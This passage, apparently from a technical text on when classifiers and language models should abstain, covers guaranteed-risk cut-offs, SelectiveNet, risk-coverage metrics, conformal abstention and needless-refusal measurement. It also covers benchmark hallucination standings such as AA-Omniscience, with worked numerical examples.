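Geifman and El-Yaniv relied on this distinction in 2017 when they used the largest class probability as a confidence score for image classifiers. Critics had objected that softmax outputs aren't real probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv replied that selective classification only needs a coherent ranking. They compared the largest class probability with the amount by which predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off. The two scores gave nearly identical curves of error against coverage on CIFAR-10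 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, the largest class probability was clearly better, with about 10% error at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for the alternative.

### Finding a cut-off with a guarantee

A measured curve comes from a limited sample, so its error rates may be lower than the true ones by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm allows for this. The user states a maximum error rate, such as 2%, and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails, such as 0.001. The algorithm takes a trained classifier and searches for the cut-off that answers the most inputs while meeting the target:

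1. Run the classifier on *m* labelled examples that it did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
2. Try the confidence of the middle example as the cut-off. Count the *n* examples at or above it and the number *k* that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate, *b*, that is still plausible after seeing only *k* errors in *n* answers.
4. If *b* is below the target, try a lower cut-off, which answers more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
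5. Keep halving the remaining range, for log₂ *m* steps (rounded up), and return the last cut-off with its bound *b*.

Step 3 uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The bound *b* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

Σ (*n* choose *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*.

With no errors, this simplifies to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ′. If a classifier makes no mistakes in 100 answers, we can be 99.9% confident only that its true error rate is below about 6.7%. With no mistakes in 1,000 answers, the bound falls to about 0.7%. Showing that a classifier meets a strict target therefore takes many labelled examples, even if it rarely errs.

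The algorithm tries several cut-offs, and a lucky sample could make any of them look better than it is. It therefore divides δ by the number of steps to get δ′. With 25,000 examples there are 15 steps. If δ is 0.001, each step fails with a probability of at most 0.001/15, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.001.

The best-known result is for the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the true label is not among the network's five best guesses. They chose the cut-off using half of about 50,000 labelled images and tested it on the other half. For a 2% error target with 99.9% confidence, the network answered 59.35% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong. An older network, VGG-16, answered 53.5% with the same target.

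These figures don't quite support the guarantee. On the images used to choose the cut-off, ResNet-50 answered 59.38% and got 1.81% of those wrong, or about 269 errors in 14,845 answers. If its true error rate were 2%, it would make 297 errors on average, and would make 269 or fewer by chance about 5% of the time, not 0.1%. Applying the formula to these counts, with the 15 steps, gives a bound of about 2.3%. The 1.89% error rate on fresh images is still good evidence that the network's true error rate was close to the target.

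The guarantee also requires that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples, so a cut-off chosen on clear photographs carries no guarantee for blurry ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can end up far from the target if the confidence score ranks inputs badly.

### Training for a chosen coverage

The 2017 algorithm leaves the classifier unchanged and only determines when its answers are used. In 2019, Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced SelectiveNet, a network trained to classify and abstain at the same time. They compare it to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students must answer five. Alice, who studies only the five easiest topics, will probably get a better mark than Bob, who studies all ten. Similarly, a network trained to answer only 70% of inputs can concentrate on those.

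SelectiveNet has a shared body that feeds three outputs: a label, a number between 0 and 1 that says whether to answer, and a second label used only during training. For a target coverage *c*, training minimises

selective risk + 32 × max(0, *c* − coverage)²,

averaged with the ordinary loss of the second label over all the training images. The squared term penalises the network for answering too few inputs. Without the second label, the network would settle on an easy share of the images before it had learned useful features, and would do badly on new ones.

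A SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage of CIFAR-10 answered 77% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by sorting a fresh set of images by the network's answering score and setting the cut-off so that the network answered exactly 70% of them. This step needs no labels because it doesn't depend on which answers are right. With 5,000 images, a standard bound puts the true coverage within 2.8 percentage points of the target with 99.9% confidence. Controlling selective risk takes more work because someone has to label the examples.

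At 70% coverage of CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.32%, against 0.42% for an ordinary network with a cut-off on its largest class probability. That is a quarter fewer errors, but only about 22 against 29 on a test set of 10,000 images. At 95% coverage the error rates were 4.16% and 4.55%. However, SelectiveNet needs a separately trained network for each target coverage, whereas with an ordinary network the user can move the cut-off at any time.

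In 2023 Leo Feng and colleagues questioned why SelectiveNet did better. They took networks trained with SelectiveNet and similar methods, but ranked inputs by the ordinary class probabilities instead of the special outputs for abstaining. This gave lower error rates than the methods' own selection mechanisms. They concluded that the extra training had produced better classifiers, and that the classifier's own scores were a better guide to when to abstain.

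This fits Franc and colleagues' theorem that the best answers stay the same whatever the coverage target, and only the cut-off moves. The theorem assumes the system knows the true probabilities. A network with limited capacity and data might still gain from specialising, as Alice does, but the experiments give little reason to think the gain comes from a separate output for abstaining.

### Summarising the curve in one number

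To compare many confidence scores with one number each, researchers usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all coverages. A lower area is better. For the ten questions, the average of the ten selective risks is 0.204. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected selective risk when a user picks a coverage uniformly at random.

The area under the risk-coverage curve averages error over all coverage levels, but few users care about all of them equally. If a clinic can refer at most 10% of its patients to a specialist, its system must answer at least 90% of cases, so performance at 20% coverage is irrelevant. When the curves of two confidence scores cross, the score with the smaller area may have a higher error rate at the coverage the clinic needs.

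The area also combines two skills, answering correctly and ranking right answers above wrong ones. A model that gets 5% of its answers wrong has an area of 0.05 even when its scores are no better than random at picking out the wrong ones. That is far better than 0.204. In 2019 Geifman, Guy Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed subtracting the area of a perfect ranking, which puts every right answer before every wrong one. They called the remainder the excess area.

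Even after the subtraction, the model whose scores carry no information has the better result, a lower excess area. For a large batch with the same mix of chances as the ten questions, the area is 0.187 and a perfect ranking would have 0.101, so the excess is 0.086. For the model with 5% errors and useless scores, the area is 0.050 and a perfect ranking would have 0.001, so the excess is 0.049.

Another criticism concerns the low-coverage end of the curve. Suppose the model is wrongly confident about question 10, perhaps because the question is about a book that doesn't exist, and ranks it first. Selective risk starts at 0.90, falls to 0.28 at coverage 0.5 and then rises to 0.415. This model can't get its error rate below 0.28 by abstaining more, because its worst answer is the last one it would withhold. The misplaced question counts towards selective risk at every coverage and has the most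 effect at low coverage, where there are few other answers to average it with.

In 2024 Jeremias Traub and colleagues argued that the ordinary area gives such confident errors too much weight. They proposed dividing the number of wrong answers by all the questions asked, instead of only those answered, and taking the area under that curve. For the ten questions, the two measures give:

| | Correct ranking | Question 10 ranked first | Random order |
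|---|---|---|---|
| Average selective risk | 0.204 | 0.401 | 0.415 |
| Average wrong answers per question asked | 0.146 | 0.195 | 0.228 |

Under selective risk, one badly placed question makes the model look almost as bad as random ordering, even though the other nine are in the right order. Counting wrong answers per question asked, as Traub and colleagues do, puts the model nearer the middle. They found that switching measures often changed which confidence score came out best, so published rankings of these scores depend partly on the choice of measure. Their measure is also closer to the score formula, in which the error penalty multiplies the same rate, *e*.

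### Who bears the errors

In 2021 Erik Jones and colleagues found, in both image and text classification, that abstaining on low-confidence inputs can raise average accuracy while widening accuracy gaps between groups, and can even lower the accuracy of some groups. A good overall curve can therefore hide a group for whom abstaining makes things worse. One example was recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people in the training photographs are men, so a classifier can learn to use signs of gender as a shortcut and be confidently wrong about blond men.

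Abstaining on low-confidence answers can raise a classifier's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy for one group. Suppose a classifier gets 810 of 900 people right in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. A confidence cut-off then leaves 600 answers for group A, of which 588 are right, and 50 for group B, of which 25 are right. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94% and group A's rises from 90% to 98%, but group B's falls from 60% to 50% because the classifier tended to be more confident in its wrong answers about group B than in its right ones.

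Raising the cut-off can lower a group's accuracy when the confidence score ranks answers less well for that group than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* describes a similar problem, in which a single cut-off was wrong for some classes. If the score were the true probability of a right answer, raising the cut-off would remove the least reliable answers in every group, and each group's accuracy would rise or stay the same. Even then, a group with harder cases would get fewer answers, which may matter as much to its members as lower accuracy if a rejected case means a longer wait.

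Jones and colleagues also found that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the confidence distribution, a group's accuracy on a two-way decision rises steadily with more abstention if it starts above 50%, and falls steadily if it starts below. So a cut-off tends to magnify existing gaps between groups. When they trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before adding a cut-off, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. This kind of training requires group labels for the training examples, which developers often don't have.

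## Thresholding a language model's confidence after training

A confidence score and a cut-off also work for a model that writes text, without changing the model. The score is the hard part because there is no fixed list of classes to compare and, as we saw with "1912" and "In 1912", a language model splits its probability among many strings that express the same answer. It can also write a fluent sentence about a mayor who never appeared in its training text.

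Grading is also harder. Checking whether a predicted digit is a 7 takes no judgement, but someone has to decide whether "spring 1912" is correct when the reference answer is "April 1912". Every error rate below depends on such decisions.

### Early systems with a fixed list of answers

The first attempts to apply confidence thresholds to language models kept a fixed list of possible answers. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) used BERT, an early language model, to answer questions by picking a run of words from a supplied passage. The possible answers were the runs of words in that passage, and BERT gave each one a probability.

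They trained BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five collections it hadn't seen, such as trivia or questions about news stories. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 40–48% on four of the five collections and 18% on the fifth.

Thresholding BERT's largest probability worked well when all the questions came from one source, but poorly when sources were mixed. When that probability was 0.6, BERT's answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Any cut-off low enough to accept these SQuAD answers also accepted the less accurate answers to unfamiliar questions. Fumera and colleagues had found the same problem between classes of farmland.

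Kamath and colleagues left BERT alone and trained a separate program, which they called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five largest probabilities. Its training examples were 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT hadn't trained on and 1,600 from a third collection, so it never saw the kind of unfamiliar question that appeared in the test. These are the averages over all 20 pairings of collections:

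| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's largest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator helped, but it closed less than half of the gap to a perfect ranking. Grading errors accounted for some of the remaining gap. In one pairing, Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the answers that the calibrator had scored highest but the automatic grader had marked wrong, and judged 62% of them acceptable.

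A cut-off worked poorly for detecting questions that the passage didn't answer. The calibrator scored 54.0%, barely above the 48.9% from always making the most common choice. The unanswerable questions looked much like ordinary SQuAD questions, so BERT's confidence did little to distinguish them. A cut-off can catch answers that the model would probably get wrong, but we shouldn't expect it to detect that a question has no answer.

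*The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applied the recipe to text classifiers, for example to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The largest class probability was a better confidence score than the variation in predictions when random parts of the network are switched off, which needed at least 20 runs per input to match it. Larger and newer models ranked their answers better. The paper's ranking measure partly reflects accuracy, because it divides the number of badly ordered pairs by the number of all pairs, including those where both answers are right, but the finding holds after correcting for this. On one task, the paper's figures imply that an older type of network ranked the wrong answer above the right one in about 38% of the pairs that contained one of each, compared with about 15% for BERT.

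Xin and colleagues also penalized the model during fine-tuning for being more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. This reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by about 10%, although it changes the model.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because current models write their answers instead of choosing them from a list, but the problem of mixed questions remains.

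### Scores for free text

Researchers have since developed scores that don't need a list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared several on three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three collections of factual questions. They made every score abstain equally often and counted how many of the withheld answers were in fact wrong:

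- **Token probability** is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. On average, 59% of the answers it withheld were wrong.
- **Self-evaluation** shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". This reached 75%.
- **Semantic entropy** samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. This reached 85%.

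A fourth score, the probe, is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Its selective risk was almost the same as that of semantic entropy, 31.5% against 31.3%. Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers per question. A probe adds almost no computation, but it requires graded answers for training and access to the model's activations.

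Semantic entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the groups, where *p* is the share of the samples in each group. Ten identical answers give 0, while seven answers of 1912, two of 1913 and one of 1921 give 0.80. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that this number describes the whole set of samples and not the answer the user will see. In the second example, the score is the same whether the system is about to reply "1912" or "1921". The objection is sound, but it matters little when the system usually replies with the most common answer, which may be why the score did so well for Zhang and colleagues.

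Abstaining when a good confidence score is low can remove most errors, but it also withholds correct answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes a system that ranked its solutions using a second model trained to judge the steps. Abstaining on 30% of the problems cut the error rate among answered problems from 14.1% to 2.7%. Out of 1,000 problems, the system withheld about 122 wrong answers and 178 right ones. Abstaining this often is worthwhile only if the error penalty L is above 178/122, or about 1.5.

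### Conformal abstention

None of these scores comes with a cut-off. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set one using conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn a set of examples with known answers into a guarantee about the next one. The user first chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers. The procedure is then:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
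2. For each question, take the model's default answer and sample ten more with some randomness.
3. Ask the model how many of the ten mean the same as the default answer. This count is the confidence score.
4. Grade the default answer against the known one.
5. Find the lowest cut-off for which (wrong answers released + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most α.
6. Answer a new question only if its score reaches the cut-off.

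With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the cut-off may release at most nine wrong answers. If a cut-off of 6 releases twelve and a cut-off of 7 releases nine, the system uses 7. With fewer than 19 calibration questions and α = 0.05, even a cut-off that releases nothing fails the test in step 5, so the system has to abstain on everything.

The procedure guarantees that the system gives a wrong answer to a new question with probability at most α. Suppose we could add the new question to the 99 and choose the lowest cut-off that releases at most ten wrong answers among all 100. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, the probability that it receives one of those wrong answers is at most 10%. We can't grade the new question in advance, so step 5 counts it as wrong by adding 1, which gives a cut-off at least as strict as the one we would choose if we could grade it.

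The guarantee sets no minimum on how many questions the system answers, so a system that always abstains also satisfies it. If a model repeats the same false date in all ten samples, agreement between the samples can't expose the error, and the procedure can only raise the cut-off for every question.

The guarantee also limits *e*, the share of all questions that are answered wrongly, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's guaranteed-risk algorithm limits selective risk. The proof relies on the fact that raising the cut-off can never increase *e*. Selective risk can rise when a higher cut-off removes right answers. But users see only the answers, so *e* can understate how often the answers they see are wrong.

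Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro on puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, with α = 0.1 and 3,200 calibration questions. With token probability as the score, the system abstained on 21.9% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 8.4%. This is within the 10% limit, but about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. With a version of the agreement score, it abstained on only 11.7% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 8.2%, which is about 9.3% of its answers. The two scores did about equally well on trivia questions with short answers.

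One limit on the guarantee is the accuracy of the grading. On a sample of 100 puzzles, a standard measure of word overlap misjudged 45 answers. Gemini misjudged four when asked to compare each answer with the reference, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) suggests setting the grading threshold and the abstention cut-off together from a single calibration set.

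The other condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration questions and the new question makes no statistical difference. It holds if they are all drawn at random from the same source. If they aren't, the error rate can exceed α. In Kamath and colleagues' test, BERT got 19% of SQuAD questions wrong, so with a large SQuAD calibration set and α = 0.2, the procedure would let it answer everything. It would then get 52% of the trivia questions wrong.

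### Stopping partway through an answer

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the working that leads to a wrong answer tends to be longer. Applying a confidence threshold only to the finished answer saves none of that computation. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the system abstain after any token. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward, which might represent the value of passing the problem to a person or a stronger model. As we saw with rewards for abstaining, this fixed reward equals the answering threshold *t*, so the system should stop as soon as the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer falls below *t*.

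If the system knows these chances exactly, the rule is never worse on average than letting the model finish every answer, because it only gives up continuations worth less than *t*. It can still stop too early. Suppose *t* is 0.5 and the current chance of success is 0.45, but the next line of working will move it to either 0.8 or 0.1 with equal probability. Stopping now earns 0.5. Waiting one line, and stopping only if the chance drops to 0.1, earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Davidov and colleagues include a term for this loss in their analysis. They prove that the rule is the best possible only if the underlying model answers as well as any model could, and they acknowledge that real models don't meet this condition.

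Davidov and colleagues trained a small probe to estimate, at each token, the model's chance of success from its activations. They let the model finish many answers, graded them, and labeled every position in each answer right or wrong according to its grade. They tested two small models on school mathematics and on competition problems. On the competition problems, one model, Phi-3, got only 16% right without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right. The best alternative, which decided whether to abstain before the answer started, reached 34%. The other model, a Qwen model trained for mathematics, rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

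Abstaining on 90% of problems is extreme, and Phi-3 lost about 10 of the 16 correct answers it would have given per hundred problems. The main comparison also pits checking throughout only against methods that decide at the start or at one fixed point. It leaves out a cut-off applied to the finished answer, which would use more information. So the results support checking throughout over checking once, but they don't show how much accuracy early stopping loses.

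The paper confusingly states that a lower payoff for stopping makes the released answers more accurate. Under the rule, however, a lower payoff leads to fewer stops, and in the experiments accuracy rose as the system stopped more often.

The probe that Davidov and colleagues trained on school problems did nearly as well on competition problems as one trained on the competition problems themselves. Both sets are mathematics, so this is a milder change than the one Kamath and colleagues tested. The probe's ranking was enough to reach a chosen abstention rate, but Davidov and colleagues had to correct its estimates before they could apply a chosen *t* directly.

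### A movable cut-off or a trained habit

The alternative to a cut-off is abstention training, which trains the model to write "I don't know" itself. Zhang and colleagues compared the two at matched coverage, moving the cut-off until both systems answered the same number of questions. Without matching coverage, a model that answers 5% of questions almost perfectly can look better or worse than one that answers 80% of them well, depending on the measure.

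Their main example of abstention training was TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In one result, the original Qwen model gets about 398 of every 1,000 trivia questions wrong, while TruthRL and the cut-off on semantic entropy each answer 727 and abstain on 273.

| | Cut-off on the original model | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
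| Wrong answers from the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 237 | 235 |
| Net wrong answers corrected | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers remaining | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

The two systems were equally good at choosing when to abstain, and TruthRL performed better overall because its training had also made it better at answering. The averages over all nine combinations of model and question set show the same pattern. Leo Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers in 2023.

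Zhang and colleagues then trained the original models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and applied a cut-off to a confidence score. With a probe as the score, this method had a lower selective risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average overall. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points, which is roughly a tie. Two other forms of abstention training did worse than the cut-off by 8 and 9 points. Training for accuracy often damaged the models' own confidence signals, particularly in the Llama model, but the probe still worked because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after that training.

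The bigger difference is control. TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the reward for abstaining sets L and *t*, and a lower *t* should make the model answer more. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three rewards:

| Reward for abstaining | L | *t* | Coverage of the ten example questions under Chow's rule | TruthRL's coverage: Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions | TruthRL's coverage: Qwen2.5 on trivia |
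|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 40% | 45.5% | 72.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 43.4% | 72.7% |
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 80% | 38.2% | 73.9% |

The Llama model answered fewer questions as the penalty for errors fell, when it should have answered more. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. With a confidence cut-off, the operator can adjust the same model for a different error penalty by changing one number, and so use it for both a quiz game and a pharmacy.

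But a cut-off needs a score and a calibration set that resembles the questions users will ask. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each system on questions from the same collection, so their results don't show which approach works better on unfamiliar questions. A cut-off can also only release or withhold what the model has written, whereas a trained model can reply that the novel doesn't exist or ask which symptoms the user means. Selective risk doesn't measure the value of such replies.

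Abstention training can be combined with thresholding, and on Qwen3-8B a probe on top of TruthRL sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model at low coverage. However, TruthRL gives no answer to the questions it abstains on. A developer who trains a model to abstain therefore limits its coverage, and an operator with a lower L can't raise that limit by moving the cut-off.

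## Measuring wrong answers and needless refusals

Zhang and colleagues could count the correct answers that their cut-off withheld, because the model had already written them. A model trained to abstain gives no answer to grade when it abstains, so its developers have to estimate how many of its abstentions were needless.

### Four outcomes

Each question has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model answered it and whether its answer was, or would have been, correct. The numbers below are the expected counts for the ten example questions when the model answers only the six it has more than a 0.5 chance of getting right.

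| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Model would be right | Correct answer (4.80) | Needless refusal (1.05) |
| Model would be wrong, or no answer exists | Missed abstention (1.20) | Justified abstention (2.95) |

Three measures summarise the abstentions:

- **Abstention precision** is the share of abstentions that were justified: 2.95 ÷ 4 = 74%.
- **Abstention recall** is the share of the second row on which the model abstained: 2.95 ÷ 4.15 = 71%.
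- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of justified abstentions divided by the sum of all abstentions and all questions in the second row: 5.90 ÷ 8.15 = 72%.

Abstaining more usually raises recall and lowers precision. If the model answers only four questions, recall rises to 88%, precision falls to 61% and F1 stays at 72%. But at L = 3 the expected score rises from 1.2 points to 2.0, an improvement that F1 does not reflect.

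F1 also includes an implicit error penalty. Abstaining on one more question, which the model would get wrong with probability *q*, adds 2*q* on average to the top of the F1 fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if *q* is more than half the current F1. In the example, the best possible F1 is 0.73, which the model reaches by answering five questions. It should therefore abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 0.37, which corresponds to *t* = 0.63 and L = 1.7. In general, a developer who tunes the cut-off to maximise F1 is implicitly setting L to 2/F1 − 1, which depends on how well the model does on that test.

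F1 gives no direct credit for correct answers. OpenAI points out that a small model that can't understand Māori can say so, while a model that can understand some has to estimate its confidence. If the first model abstains on every question in a Māori test, its abstentions have 100% precision, recall and F1. The second model might answer half the questions correctly and still get a lower F1.

### Estimating what the model would have answered

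Evaluators can estimate needless refusals by forcing an answer, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does, and grading it. They can learn little from a single forced answer, but the total over a large test is informative. With 1,000 questions in the same mix as the ten examples, the model would abstain on 400 and get about 105 of those right when forced to answer.

Some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of its forced answers right, so a quarter of its abstentions look needless. If a model gets 40 of 100 forced answers right and we assume that it either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knew about 20 and guessed another 20 correctly. Whether to subtract the guesses depends on the purpose, since a lucky guess earns a point under the scoring rule but few users would mind if the model withheld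 it.

Forcing a model to answer may also change how it behaves. A model trained to abstain might still write "I don't know", or answer more carelessly than it would by choice. Evaluators could instead use the model's answers from before abstention training, but that training can change which questions the model gets right, as it did with TruthRL.

The other approach is to sample many answers to each question and grade them all. If 3 of 10 sampled answers are right, the model has roughly a 30% chance of answering correctly. To fill in the table, an evaluator must then decide whether 3 out of 10 means that the model could have answered. If the evaluator requires at least half the samples to be right, an abstention on this question is justified, but if one is enough, it is needless. The evaluator can avoid choosing a threshold by counting the abstention as 0.3 of a needless refusal, as the example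 table does. However the samples are scored, generating ten answers per question takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

### A model that always abstains

Measures that count only wrong answers are flawed because a model that never answers gets a perfect score. The table compares three policies on the ten questions.

| | Always abstain | Answer six | Answer all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
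| Wrong answers per question asked | 0% | 12% | 41.5% |
| Abstention recall | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| Abstention precision | 41.5% | 74% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 0% | 48% | 58.5% |
| Expected score at L = 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Never answering does best on the first two rows of the table, and always answering does best on accuracy. Answering six questions does best on only two of the table's measures, precision and the score at L = 1. Selective risk doesn't solve the problem either, because it is undefined when a model answers nothing and is 5% when a model answers only question 1.

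A developer could reduce the error rate simply by making the model abstain more, so a report of fewer hallucinations means little unless it also includes the number of correct answers.

### SimpleQA at three penalties

SimpleQA's three-way grading counts wrong answers separately from unattempted questions. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the answer nor contradicts it. If the right year is 1912, "probably 1913, but I'm not certain" counts as incorrect, and "I'd need to check" counts as not attempted.

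The shares given earlier for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) and o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) lead to these scores per 100 questions:

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini leads only when L = 0. It gets two more questions right and 49 more wrong, so the ranking reverses once L is above 2/49, or about 0.04. We don't need to know the error penalty precisely to choose between these models, as long as a wrong answer costs at least a twentieth of what a right answer is worth.

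Whether either model is better than one that always abstains depends much more on L. gpt-5-thinking-mini has a positive score only when L is below 22/26, or about 0.85. At L = 3 its score is negative, which means it answered many questions on which it should have abstained. It could still be useful for ordinary questions, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard.

The harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right doesn't require choosing L, but it implies a value for it. This score is 0.30 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.24 for o4-mini, which ranks them sensibly. By the same reasoning as for abstention F1, answering one more question raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half of the current score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that is a chance of about 15%, or L = 0.17. The implied penalty is always below 1 for this score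 and never below 1 for abstention F1, so a developer would tune a model in opposite directions depending on which one they reported.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test with an explicit penalty for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed easy or ambiguous ones. Models answer without a search engine or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they are not given a value for L.

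A second model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the Omniscience Index is

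100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, so L = 1 and *t* = 0.5. Partially correct answers score 0, the same as abstentions.

In the 2025 results, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on everything would have come fourth. This is the correct result for L = 1, because the models below zero gave more wrong answers than right ones, and someone who weighs the two equally would do better without their answers. Jackson and colleagues call it a limitation of the index, but add that it matters little in practice because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

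### What the hallucination rate leaves out

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. It is easy to mistake for selective risk. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong, its selective risk is 1% and its hallucination rate is 100%.

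In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These figures imply that Haiku got about 22% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 about 49%. Leaving out partially correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, against 56% of GPT-5's, so users had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it abstained more often, and it gave fewer than half as many correct answers.

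The same formula explains how a model can lead on accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. When GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, it had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. On the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, which amounts to 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of 20.

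### Standings in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test on 27 October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones and corrected errors. The new version has 3,000 questions, and models score 2 points lower on average. Artificial Analysis also published a new sample of questions, and the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated.

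Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, ahead of Carbon's 11%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon's accuracy as 58%, ten points above Argon's, and puts the hallucination rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 50%.

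These figures are enough to estimate how many questions each model got right and wrong, because the net score is the difference between the two. The table's figures are rounded, and the accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Score at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4 | 38 | 11% | 58 | 54 | 46 |
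| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 65 | 48 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but out of every 100 questions, Fable answers 20 more correctly and 20 more incorrectly. Argon is far ahead at L = 3, and Fable is far ahead at L = 0. Fable is also better than Carbon when L is below about 0.56, for example when a user is brainstorming and will check every answer.

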